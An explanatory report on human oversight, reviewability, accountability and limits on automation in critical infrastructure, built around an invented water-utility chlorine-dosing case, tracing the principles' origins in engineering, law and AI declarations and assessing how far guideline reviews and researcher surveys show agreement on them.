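# Human oversight, reviewability, accountability and limits on automation in critical infrastructure: how far AI researchers and ethicists agree

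## What do the four principles require?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions with serious consequences, such as who receives a welfare payment, whether the police release a suspect, or how much of a chemical goes into a town's water. Four principles recur in writing on how to govern such uses. Human oversight requires that people be able to monitor an AI system, understand its outputs, and correct, override or stop it. Reviewability requires that someone can later establish who decided what, how, and on what basis. Accountability requires an identified person or body to explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The fourth principle requires organisations that run critical infrastructure to limit how far they rely on automated outputs. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, communications and finance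 whose failure would seriously harm society. An automated output is any prediction, score, recommendation, decision or action that a system produces without a person working it out.

An invented case helps distinguish the four principles. A water utility adds chlorine to drinking water. Too little leaves germs alive, and far too much is hazardous. The utility (the "deployer" in policy language) has bought an AI system from a software company (the "developer", which EU law calls the provider). Every few minutes the system reads sensors for flow, temperature and the chlorine remaining in the treated water, and calculates a dose. At three in the morning, with one operator on shift, it recommends raising the dose from 1.5 to 2.4 milligrams per litre. The increase is unnecessary because a film of dirt is making the chlorine sensor read low, but nobody knows this yet.

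### Recommendation, approval and action

The next step depends on how the utility has connected the system to the pump. The system may only recommend a dose, displaying the figure 2.4 and leaving the operator to choose a dose and type it in. It may instead load 2.4 into the pump's controller, which applies the figure only after the operator presses a button to approve it. Or it may set the pump to 2.4 at once, and the operator sees a new line in the log and perhaps a control for reversing the change.

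Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting such arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing takes effect, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the system carries on, the person is at most a "switch" and is on the loop. The test separates designs that look almost identical on a screen, such as a button that approves a dose change and a display that reads "dose will change in 60 seconds unless cancelled". An older scale of automation levels puts the second design one step above the first, as if it only gave the machine a little more authority. But if the operator falls asleep, the dose stays the same under the first design and changes under the second.

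By this test the recommendation and the approval button both put the operator in the loop. They differ in how much thinking they require, and habit can reduce it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives a police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 the police force in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the custody decisions, but in practice they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS links this to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the system has missed. It advises deployers to treat a system as if it were acting by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. For the utility, that would mean planning for a night when the operator copies whatever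 figure appears.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A person can also have authority over whether the utility uses the system at all. The European Commission's expert group on AI called this "human in command" in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the term as overseeing the system's overall activity and deciding when and how to use it, including deciding not to. In the dosing case, the utility's managers have this authority. They choose whether AI may set chlorine doses, within what range, and what would make them withdraw it, but they don't need to be on duty when it sets a dose.

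Command is separate from the other two. A utility might require an operator to approve every dose and still have no manager with the authority to stop using the system. The arrangement with the least oversight is "out of the loop", in which the system runs with no direct human intervention. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, gives the example of automatic climate control in a building and considers the arrangement reasonable only for narrow tasks where mistakes matter little.

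Sources use these labels differently. The expert group's text, as reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, counts intervention during a system's design as "on the loop". If an engineer set a maximum dose last March, Baum and Laux would call that an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, provided the engineer can revisit the limit in light of experience. datos.gob.es classes setting limits as "in command". The terms differ again for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions to complete a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an "approver" as a user whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for a consequential step. Such an approver might never see most of the night's doses. Here, "in the loop" means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect, and "on the loop" means that the system acts by itself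 while a person watches and can intervene.

### When a person's presence counts as oversight

Putting someone in one of these positions doesn't by itself give the utility oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce risk, and hold that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise problems and the control to act on them. Researchers at the University of York add that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills. To catch the dirty sensor, the night operator needs a second way of measuring chlorine, some idea of how sensors fail, ten minutes, and permission to refuse the dose without getting into trouble. If any of these is missing, the operator can still press the approval button, but doing so gives very little protection. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits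 of Safe AI Deployment*, say that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined computation lends a "veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. The EU's AI Act likewise requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be effective.

Baum and Laux go further, arguing that someone who must approve every output is part of the process, whereas oversight is done from outside it. One person can do both jobs, but approving outputs may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs.

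Much useful oversight happens after individual decisions have been made. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies how the system behaves over many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In the dosing case, the systemic overseer probably has the best chance of catching the fault. One low reading could have many causes as far as the operator can tell, but an engineer looking at a month of data would see the recommended dose rise gradually and drop back each time somebody cleaned the sensor.

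Manheim and Homewood would call the operator's refusal control, not oversight. They use "control" for preventing failures before or during operation, and "oversight" mainly for detecting and remedying them afterwards and for governance. EDPS, by contrast, focuses on people who can step in before an output takes effect. So two experts could both endorse "human oversight" of the waterworks but have different employees in mind.

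### Reviewability, transparency and explanation

Suppose the operator approves the dose, and by breakfast customers are calling to complain about the taste. An investigator will want the sensor readings, the model version, the name of whoever approved the change, and the time they took to approve it. The investigator will learn more by asking about earlier decisions, such as who cut sensor cleaning from weekly to monthly and what the developer told the utility about faulty sensors.

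Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, based their idea of reviewability on questions of this kind. They call for targeted records at every stage, from deciding to commission a system to building, using and later investigating it. They model reviewability on English administrative law, in which judges generally consider whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right.

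An explanation covers much less. "The dose rose because measured chlorine fell below target" accurately explains why the system produced 2.4, but it doesn't point anyone to the cleaning schedule. Transparency, meaning openness about how a system works, can cover a great deal and still not help. The utility could publish its code and three years of readings from every sensor, and the one relevant entry would be very hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, itself makes a system opaque. They want records that suit the people entitled to an account, who might be the regulator and not the public.

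Even when records are good, auditing them for past errors works only if the audit can identify what happened, as Manheim and Homewood point out. The log from the dirty sensor will look consistent because it shows a low chlorine reading followed by a higher dose. Unless someone took a second measurement, the records may contain no sign of the mistake.

### Accountability, blame and liability

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, treat accountability as a relation between an agent, who must justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question the agent and pass judgment. A description of a particular case must specify who answers to whom, about what, by what standard, through what procedure and with what consequences. For example, a water utility answers to the drinking-water regulator for the safety of the supply, by legal quality standards, through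 an inspection that may end in a penalty. An AI developer answers to the utility under their contract. A manager who feels guilty may be morally responsible, but is accountable only if someone else can question them.

People tend to blame whoever was nearest, here the operator who pressed the button. But the operator didn't choose the cleaning schedule and may have had no second sensor to consult. A proper account of a failure may well clear the person closest to it. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS wants failures to trigger systemic reviews, "not scapegoating".

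Legal liability is also different. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental economic body's AI principles, reserves the word "liability" for adverse legal implications of what someone did or failed to do. The utility's insurer could compensate every customer without anyone explaining what happened, and the utility could owe the regulator an explanation for a dose that never broke a legal limit.

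### Limits on reliance

The fourth principle applies to the plant more than to the people watching it. Chlorinated water leaves the works within hours, so a mistaken dose may be on its way to the taps before anybody notices. The utility should therefore limit the damage a bad output can do and make sure the works can run without the AI. It might fit a separate controller that caps the dose whatever the system computes, and have operators dose by hand often enough to keep the skill. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, takes a similar approach to operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Oversight can't replace these measures. EDPS advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

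In the dosing case, the duties are roughly as follows. They need some adapting because the EDPS and Cobbe and colleagues had decisions about individual people in mind.

| Principle | Before the decision | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Developer discloses known failures; utility trains operators and gives them written authority to refuse a dose | Operator checks the figure against a hand sample, then approves, changes or stops it | Utility studies when operators overrode the system and whether they were right |
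| Reviewability | Developer documents data and tests; utility records why it bought the system and who set its limits | System logs readings, model version and dose; operator notes a reason | Utility and developer open the relevant records to an investigator |
| Accountability | Utility and developer agree who answers for what | Operator can pass a doubtful case to a named manager | Utility answers to the regulator, developer to the utility, operator to the manager |
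| Limits on reliance | Developer builds in a way to disconnect the AI; utility caps the dose separately | Operator switches to manual dosing when measurements conflict | Utility decides whether the system should keep the job |

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose the pump acts by itself and the night operator's login only allows viewing. The system records every reading, calculation and dose to the second, so an investigator can later reconstruct the whole event. The decision is fully reviewable, but nobody on site had the power to stop it. Something similar happened in 2020, when the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40 per cent of students received lower marks than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

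Conversely, an operator who distrusts the figure and refuses the dose has overseen the system well, but if they tell nobody, the sensor will still be dirty for the next shift. The utility might also name the operator as responsible for dosing but give them view-only access. It would then have someone to hold to account but no oversight. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, in which people carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

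The principles depend on one another. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, pairs "answerability", which establishes who is accountable, with "auditability", which establishes how others can hold them to account. A regulator needs records to check what a utility says, and those records are of little use if nobody has the authority to demand them. An operator can also oversee the dosing far more easily when a separate cap already prevents the worst doses.

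### The claim of agreement

Most AI researchers and ethicists are said to support these four principles. Official documents offer some evidence for this claim. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* reproduces 15 lists from governments and international bodies, counting two for Brazil. Accountability appears in 13 of them and oversight in seven. Reviewability does not appear by that name, though nearly all the lists include transparency and one includes auditability. None includes limits on automation in critical infrastructure.

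But officials drew up these lists, so they don't show what researchers and ethicists think. It is also unclear what someone who supports a principle has agreed to. One supporter of "human oversight" may want an operator to approve every chlorine dose, even if that means staffing the works all night. Another may be content with a stop button, and a third with a board that reviews the contract once a year. The Commission's expert group remarked that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". What has anyone measured about support for the four principles, and what does that support commit a utility, a developer or a government to doing?

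## Where did the principles come from?

All four principles are older than the AI systems people now apply them to. Engineers, lawyers, campaigners and scholars of government developed them separately to address different problems. Oversight, reviewability and accountability then became common in declarations on AI, but limits on automation in critical infrastructure mostly did not.

### Before AI

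The idea of setting an operator above a machine comes from engineering. In 1978 the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying how people could control undersea vehicles from a distance. They described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. On this scale, a computer that waits for a person's approval is one level below a computer that acts unless the person stops it within a set time, such as 60 seconds. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to know how people and computers could share a task, and they didn't address who is entitled to a human decision.

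French lawmakers took up that question in the same year. The press had revealed a government plan to link citizens' files across ministries, and the data protection law that followed barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. Government offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis for a decision. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of their personal traits. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the right and adds exceptions. For instance, a company may decide automatically where a contract requires it or the person consents, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result.

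The word "solely" narrows the rule considerably. If a clerk really considers each loan refusal, the decision falls outside the rule, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the clerk does. These laws also cover only decisions about people, so they don't apply to the chlorine dose at the waterworks.

The word "meaningful" came from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling for "meaningful human control" over attacks in 2013. It worried that a soldier might press a button in response to a prompt on a screen, knowing nothing else about the target. The US Defense Department had adopted a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in 2012. Diplomats have argued over such wording at United Nations talks since 2014.

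Reviewability grew out of administrative law, because judges can't review a decision without some account of how it was made. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to examine the record behind an agency's decision. A British statute of 1958 required many tribunals to give reasons on request. A French law of 1978 extended the idea to computers by letting people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

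In public administration, accountability describes how officials answer to ministers and ministers to parliament. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of government, defined it in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum. Novelli and colleagues later applied much the same structure to AI. The computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum had already explained in 1996 why accountability is harder to maintain for software: many people write a program, everybody treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership while disclaiming liability.

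Safety engineers learned to limit automation partly from accidents. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software to prevent overdoses. Earlier models also had hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam when the settings are wrong. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Standards for industrial plants now generally keep the system that protects a plant separate from the one that runs it. The waterworks' separate cap on chlorine doses applies the same principle, since engineers expect both the software and the operator to fail eventually.

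### From a conference to a statute

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), participants split into groups to discuss which basic principles they could all accept. They ended up with 23, which the institute published as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories, who took on no enforceable obligations by signing.

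The Asilomar item on courts allows an autonomous system to take part in judicial decisions as long as it gives a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. This is weaker than French law was four decades earlier. Asilomar's wording on responsibility is also mild, describing designers and builders as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems. The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, from the civil-society coalition The Public Voice, places primary responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI.

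Three more lists appeared within seven weeks in the spring of 2019. On 8 April, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission from companies, universities and civil society published their guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that only four of the 52 were ethicists. In May the governments of the OECD adopted principles that an expert group had prepared. The OECD revised these in 2024, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission counts more than 47 countries that now adhere to them.

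The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* followed on 25 May. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and leading universities and research institutes endorsed the text the same day. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. Zeng told reporters that the drafters hoped to start a dialogue with other countries, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

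The Beijing text asks developers to make "the system more traceable, auditable and accountable", which is odd because a dosing program cannot answer to a regulator. Another item asks researchers and developers to consider the risks of their products and act on them, but does not say to whom they must answer. Three weeks later a national expert committee issued eight principles, which DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) translates. The central government backs them, though AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) classes them as aspirational.

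UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, appointed 24 independent experts, balanced by region, to draft global principles. They produced a first draft in the spring of 2020, which governments then reviewed line by line. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, which delegates discussed for over 40 hours between the two formal sessions.

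Some of those arguments directly concerned the four principles. Nearly all delegates wanted to rule out legal personality for AI systems, so that oversight and final decisions would stay with people. Japan replied that there was no international consensus and that the question might matter later. Delegates also stopped describing being informed about algorithmic processing as a right, which weakened the text on reviewability. Singapore worried that a passage on sharing code or datasets in cases of serious threats to human rights didn't specify who should receive them.

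UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis", and its non-binding status probably made agreement easier. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, partly because the text would not affect national law anyway. All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, as AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) reports. The United States, then outside UNESCO, had attended the negotiations as an observer.

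Binding law came in September 2024, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. It had negotiated the text with the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan. Once enough states have ratified the convention, it binds those that have done so. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and leaves each state some choice about how to deal with other companies.

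The EU's AI Act goes further by placing duties directly on developers and deployers. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and national governments amended it heavily before adopting it. Its duties take effect in stages, and the detailed rules on oversight and logging apply only to high-risk systems.

| Text | Human oversight | Reviewability | Accountability | Limits on reliance in infrastructure | Whom it binds |
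|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | People choose what to delegate | People can find out why a system caused harm | Designers have a moral stake in the consequences | None | Nobody |
| EU expert group, 2019 | First of seven requirements | Traceability and auditability | Includes redress for harm | None specific; asks for a fallback plan when a system fails | Nobody |
| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | People can override or retire a system that risks undue harm | Traceable data, processes and decisions | Organisations answer according to their role | None | Nobody |
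| Beijing, 2019 | "Controllability", with no named overseer | Traceable, auditable systems | A quality of the system | None | Nobody |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Individual and public oversight | Audit and impact assessment | Always traceable to people or existing legal entities | None | Nobody |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Suited to context and risk | Documentation that affected people can use to seek a remedy | For harm to rights, democracy and the rule of law | None | States that ratify |
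| EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers build it in; deployers assign trained people | Automatic logs | Separate duties, with fines | Extra duties for some safety components; no ceiling on reliance | Developers and deployers |

Few of the texts deal specifically with infrastructure. Among the voluntary ones, the closest is the expert group's fallback plan, under which a system in trouble might switch to simple rules or ask a human operator before continuing. The AI Act classes AI that serves as a safety component in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure as high-risk. It therefore requires logs and human oversight, but it doesn't limit how much a utility that meets these duties can rely on the system. Security agencies such as CISA, which work in the safety engineers' tradition, give more direct advice to limit reliance.

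### Choosing, ceding and overriding

Asilomar, UNESCO and the AI Act all support human oversight, but their wording commits people to quite different things. Under Asilomar, people should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to meet objectives people have set. This protects the choice to delegate, so managers who hand every decision to a machine still comply if they chose to do so and the machine serves their aims.

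The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises UNESCO's text as saying that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". "As a rule" allows exceptions but doesn't specify them. "Ceded" could mean that no person takes part, or that a person takes part without thinking. "Life and death decisions" fits a drone strike or the withdrawal of a ventilator, but chlorine dosing in water treatment is harder to classify. A bad dose could kill, but an operator adjusting a pump probably wouldn't call it a life and death decision.

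Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such prohibition. It requires the developer to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements ensure that people can intervene, but a system may run for months without anyone doing so.

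Suppose an ambulance service lets software rank emergency calls and send out crews while a dispatcher watches and can override it. This satisfies Asilomar's principle if the service freely chose the arrangement. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk but permits it if the dispatcher can really intervene. UNESCO's rule against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI is harder to apply, because the order of the calls may determine who survives. A government could argue that a dispatcher who can override the software hasn't ceded the decision.

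Suppose instead that dispatchers must approve every ranking, and that they are untrained and spend two seconds on each. The service can tell UNESCO that people make the decisions, but it would struggle to comply with the AI Act. Which text is stricter therefore depends on the case, and a person could sincerely support all three without having decided what an ambulance service should do.

The texts also address different groups. Asilomar's "humans" could mean anyone, UNESCO's recommendation is addressed to governments, and the AI Act places the duty on companies that regulators can fine.

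### The second Singapore Consensus

All this wording is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent may take hundreds of small actions where older systems produced one output. Singapore hosted a second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 18 and 19 May 2026, a year after the first. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome as the second Singapore Consensus on research priorities, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

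A steering committee of 14 oversaw the work. It included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark's institute helped run the secretariat with Singapore's media and technology regulator and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, from universities, government safety institutes, civil society and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

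The companion report sets out ten principles. Five deal with limiting an agent's access, testing it before release, defending it against attack, keeping groups of agents stable, and checking that an agent still behaves as it did when it was approved. The other five are auditability, legibility, traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. Several of them split up older ideas. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did, legibility means that they can understand why, and traceable identity establishes which agent acted and on whose behalf. Together, these three cover much of what reviewability covers for a single decision.

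Oversight similarly divides into interruptibility and human oversight. Interruptibility requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, by means the agent cannot tamper with. Human oversight concerns when people must make a decision themselves. Since nobody can approve every step, Bengio and colleagues ask for human decisions at defined points that depend on the risk and on whether the action is reversible.

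Neither accountability nor limits on reliance in critical infrastructure has its own principle. Traceable identity makes it easier to find out who should be held responsible. The closest principle to a limit on reliance is least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its current task needs. An agent that could read the chlorine sensors but not change the pump would satisfy it.

The word "consensus" should be used with some care here. The writers started from laws, official guidance, company documents and research, looked for practices that several sources recommended, and revised the text after comments from participants and reviewers. They describe the companion report's findings as exploratory and stress that the main report is a scientific agenda, "not a policy document". Neither report binds the companies whose employees contributed to it.

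### Borrowed sentences

Some later documents repeat earlier passages almost unchanged. In January 2026 a coalition met in New Orleans to ratify Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to Hardin's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026), its members included faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners. The declaration repeats Asilomar's clause about choosing how and whether to delegate, but omits the part about human-chosen objectives. It also repeats Asilomar's sentence on finding out why a system caused harm and adds "as well as who is responsible", which extends the principle from diagnosing failures to accountability. The heading "Meaningful Human Control" echoes the weapons debate, and a ban on legal personhood for AI matches the provision that Japan had questioned at UNESCO.

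Legislators also borrow principles. A California resolution introduced in 2023, reproduced on LegiScan, lists the 23 Asilomar principles. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's side-by-side list, the headings in Brazil's national AI strategy follow the OECD's almost word for word, and Scotland's strategy draws on the OECD too. The EU AI Act's preamble refers to the European Commission's expert group. Bengio and colleagues in turn quote the AI Act on logs and stop buttons and the OECD on traceability.

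This is normal drafting practice, and it helps companies that operate in several countries, because they can follow one definition of a log instead of five. But two texts that share a sentence can't count as independent discoveries of the same idea.

### Who had little part in the writing

Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, examined 116 documents on AI ethics that governments, companies, universities and nonprofits had issued by early 2020. Organisations in the United States and Britain produced more than a third of them. Three came from China and two from India, and no African or South American country was represented except through international organisations. Part of the gap may come from the search, which covered seven European languages. It would have missed guidelines available only in Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese, the main language of Brazil.

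A team based mostly in Brazil also searched in Portuguese and Chinese, and collected 200 documents for *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022). Most still came from Western Europe and North America, so language explains only some of the imbalance. The paper also cites an earlier review by the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, in which women made up 31 per cent of authors after he excluded documents from one research institute led by women.

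UNESCO acknowledges in the preamble to its recommendation that low- and middle-income countries have had too small a part in the debate, and its procedure partly addressed this. The recommendation's paragraph on living in peaceful and interconnected societies draws on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy which holds that people are people through other people. When Britain asked where the idea had come from, UNESCO's rapporteur cited African philosophers. However, only 48 member states sent written comments on the first draft.

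The contributors' occupations matter as well as their geography. Asilomar gathered researchers and entrepreneurs. The Singapore contributors list AI companies, universities, government bodies and policy institutes as their employers, but none lists a water, power or railway operator. These operators would have to staff the night shift and keep a plant running when the AI fails, and their absence may help explain why the declarations contain so little about either task.

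## Do AI researchers and ethicists really agree on them?

The evidence for agreement usually comes from teams that have collected published AI guidelines, sorted their contents into themes and counted how many documents mention each theme. These counts are good evidence of what organisations publish, but much weaker evidence of what researchers and ethicists think. A few teams have surveyed AI researchers directly, but none of the surveys discussed here asked about all four principles, and most of the relevant questions only touch on one of them.

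### Counting principles in guidelines

In one of the first counts, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched link collections and Google until April 2019 and found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Two reviewers coded the texts independently, using categories drawn from the documents themselves, and identified 11 principles. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility (which includes accountability and liability) in 60, and privacy in 47. No principle appears in all the documents, and only these five appear in more than half.

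Human oversight isn't among the five, or even the 11. The nearest category is freedom and autonomy, found in 34 documents, but it covers things like consent and self-determination, which a company could respect without letting anyone stop its system. Some documents recommend oversight as a way to achieve transparency, others as a way to achieve fairness or prevent harm, and they treat audits in much the same way. The 84 documents may therefore contain a good deal of support for oversight, but we can't tell how much from the published totals.

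Jessica Fjeld and colleagues gave human control of technology its own category in a 2020 review of 36 documents. They left out documents about a single application, such as facial recognition, and kept the sample small so that readers could compare documents side by side. According to Corrêa and colleagues' summary of the results, 69 per cent of the documents called for human control, while 97 per cent mentioned accountability and 94 per cent mentioned transparency or explainability.

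Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents, drawn mainly from two online inventories. Ten researchers coded the documents, and then one person reclassified all 200 for consistency. The most common of the 17 final categories combines transparency, explainability and auditability, though auditability was separate in the team's first list. There is no category for human oversight, so a clause requiring a person to approve each decision might fall under freedom and autonomy, or under "human-centeredness", which the team admits is often a catch-all.

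| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Corrêa and colleagues, 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | No category | 69% (human control) | No category |
| Reviewability | No category; transparency in 73 | No category; transparency or explainability in 94% | Auditability merged with transparency, the most common category |
| Accountability | 60, merged with responsibility and liability | 97% | Among the five most common; sixth in Asia, at 70% |
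| Limits on reliance in infrastructure | No category | No category | No category |

Whether oversight appears as a majority principle or is missing therefore depends heavily on how the researchers defined their categories. The official lists described earlier show a similar order, with accountability well ahead of oversight.

Documents in the same category can also recommend different things. Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of transparency. One calls for algorithmic audits and gives individuals a right to know about the system. The other says people should be able to examine the model and its data, but it doesn't mention audits or give anyone a duty to explain. Jobin and colleagues found that audits were proposed mainly by data protection offices and nonprofits, while companies were more likely to suggest technical solutions. Few documents define responsibility. Those that name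 a responsible party choose developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they disagree on whether an AI system could itself be held to account.

These counts have a more basic flaw as evidence of researchers' views, because each document counts once, whoever wrote it and however many people agree with it. The 84 documents include three reports from one research institute, AI Now, and two versions of the same text from the engineering association IEEE. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, while academic and research institutions issued nine and professional and scientific societies seven. A company's guidelines also don't show that its engineers agree with them.

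The samples also overlap. Both the 84 documents and the 200 include the Toronto Declaration, a human rights text on machine learning, and the guidelines of the Finnish software company Tieto. The larger review extends the earlier one but isn't wholly independent confirmation of its findings.

### Asking researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from September and October 2019. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. They asked each respondent about five issues, drawn at random from 13, and "how important is it for tech companies and governments to carefully manage" each one over the next ten years. The scale ran from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

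Nearly every issue averaged about 2.5. The top five included preventing the failure of critical AI systems, bias in criminal justice and the safety of autonomous vehicles. Oversight, reviewability and accountability weren't on the list. Even if they had been, their scores wouldn't have shown much about priorities, because almost every issue scored highly. People can also agree that a problem needs careful management without agreeing on a remedy.

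In the same survey, 68 per cent of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it did, and 59 per cent supported review before publication for research with some chance of doing harm. The second question was about scientific papers, so it doesn't show whether respondents thought an investigator should be able to reconstruct how a chlorine dose was set. The survey is also now mainly of historical interest, since it took place three years before the release of ChatGPT.

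A much larger survey followed in the summer of 2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses come from only about 4 per cent of those invited. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was available only in English. People who answer a survey about the social effects of AI may well care more about them than people who don't.

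This survey contains the closest thing to a direct question about one of the four principles. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for those systems' impacts. The result surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had expected researchers to pass responsibility on to users.

The statement covers only part of accountability as defined earlier. "Held responsible" could mean paying compensation, losing a job or explaining oneself to a regulator. "The people who create AI systems" could mean a company or an individual programmer. The statement leaves out the deployer. In the waterworks example, a researcher could agree with it and still think the utility should answer for the bad dose, because the utility cut back on cleaning the sensor. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier publication on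 the same survey, reports that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

Respondents also chose among four statements about how far AI systems should explain their decisions, some of which set explanation against accuracy. On average, the researchers cared less about explanations than the British public did. This doesn't show that they care less about reviewability. Someone might accept an accurate dosing model that nobody can explain if the utility keeps complete records and takes a second measurement. The survey had no question that would separate views on explanation from views on reviewability.

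### What a single worry can show

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. About 70 people, or 1.9 per cent, mentioned a lack of human oversight. More mentioned black-box systems, whose reasoning nobody can see (3.8 per cent), overuse (3.3 per cent), uncritical use (3.0 per cent) and irresponsibility (3.0 per cent). The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent.

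Researchers who named another worry may still care about human oversight, because the question asked for only one. Somebody whose greatest fear is mass unemployment may also want every hospital system to have a stop button. Answers in the same survey depended heavily on the form of the question. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77 per cent chose misinformation and fake news when respondents could tick several items on a list of possible harms, but 8.8 per cent mentioned it when they had to name one worry in their own words. If "too little human oversight" had been on the list, far more than 1.9 per cent would probably have ticked it.

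The free-text answers suggest that oversight isn't what most researchers think of first. This reading needs some caution, because the second most common worry, "misuse" (9.9 per cent), includes incorrect or inappropriate use as well as deliberate misuse. Karanam, who did most of the coding, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific misuse. Some may have meant an organisation trusting a system too much, and others students cheating on essays.

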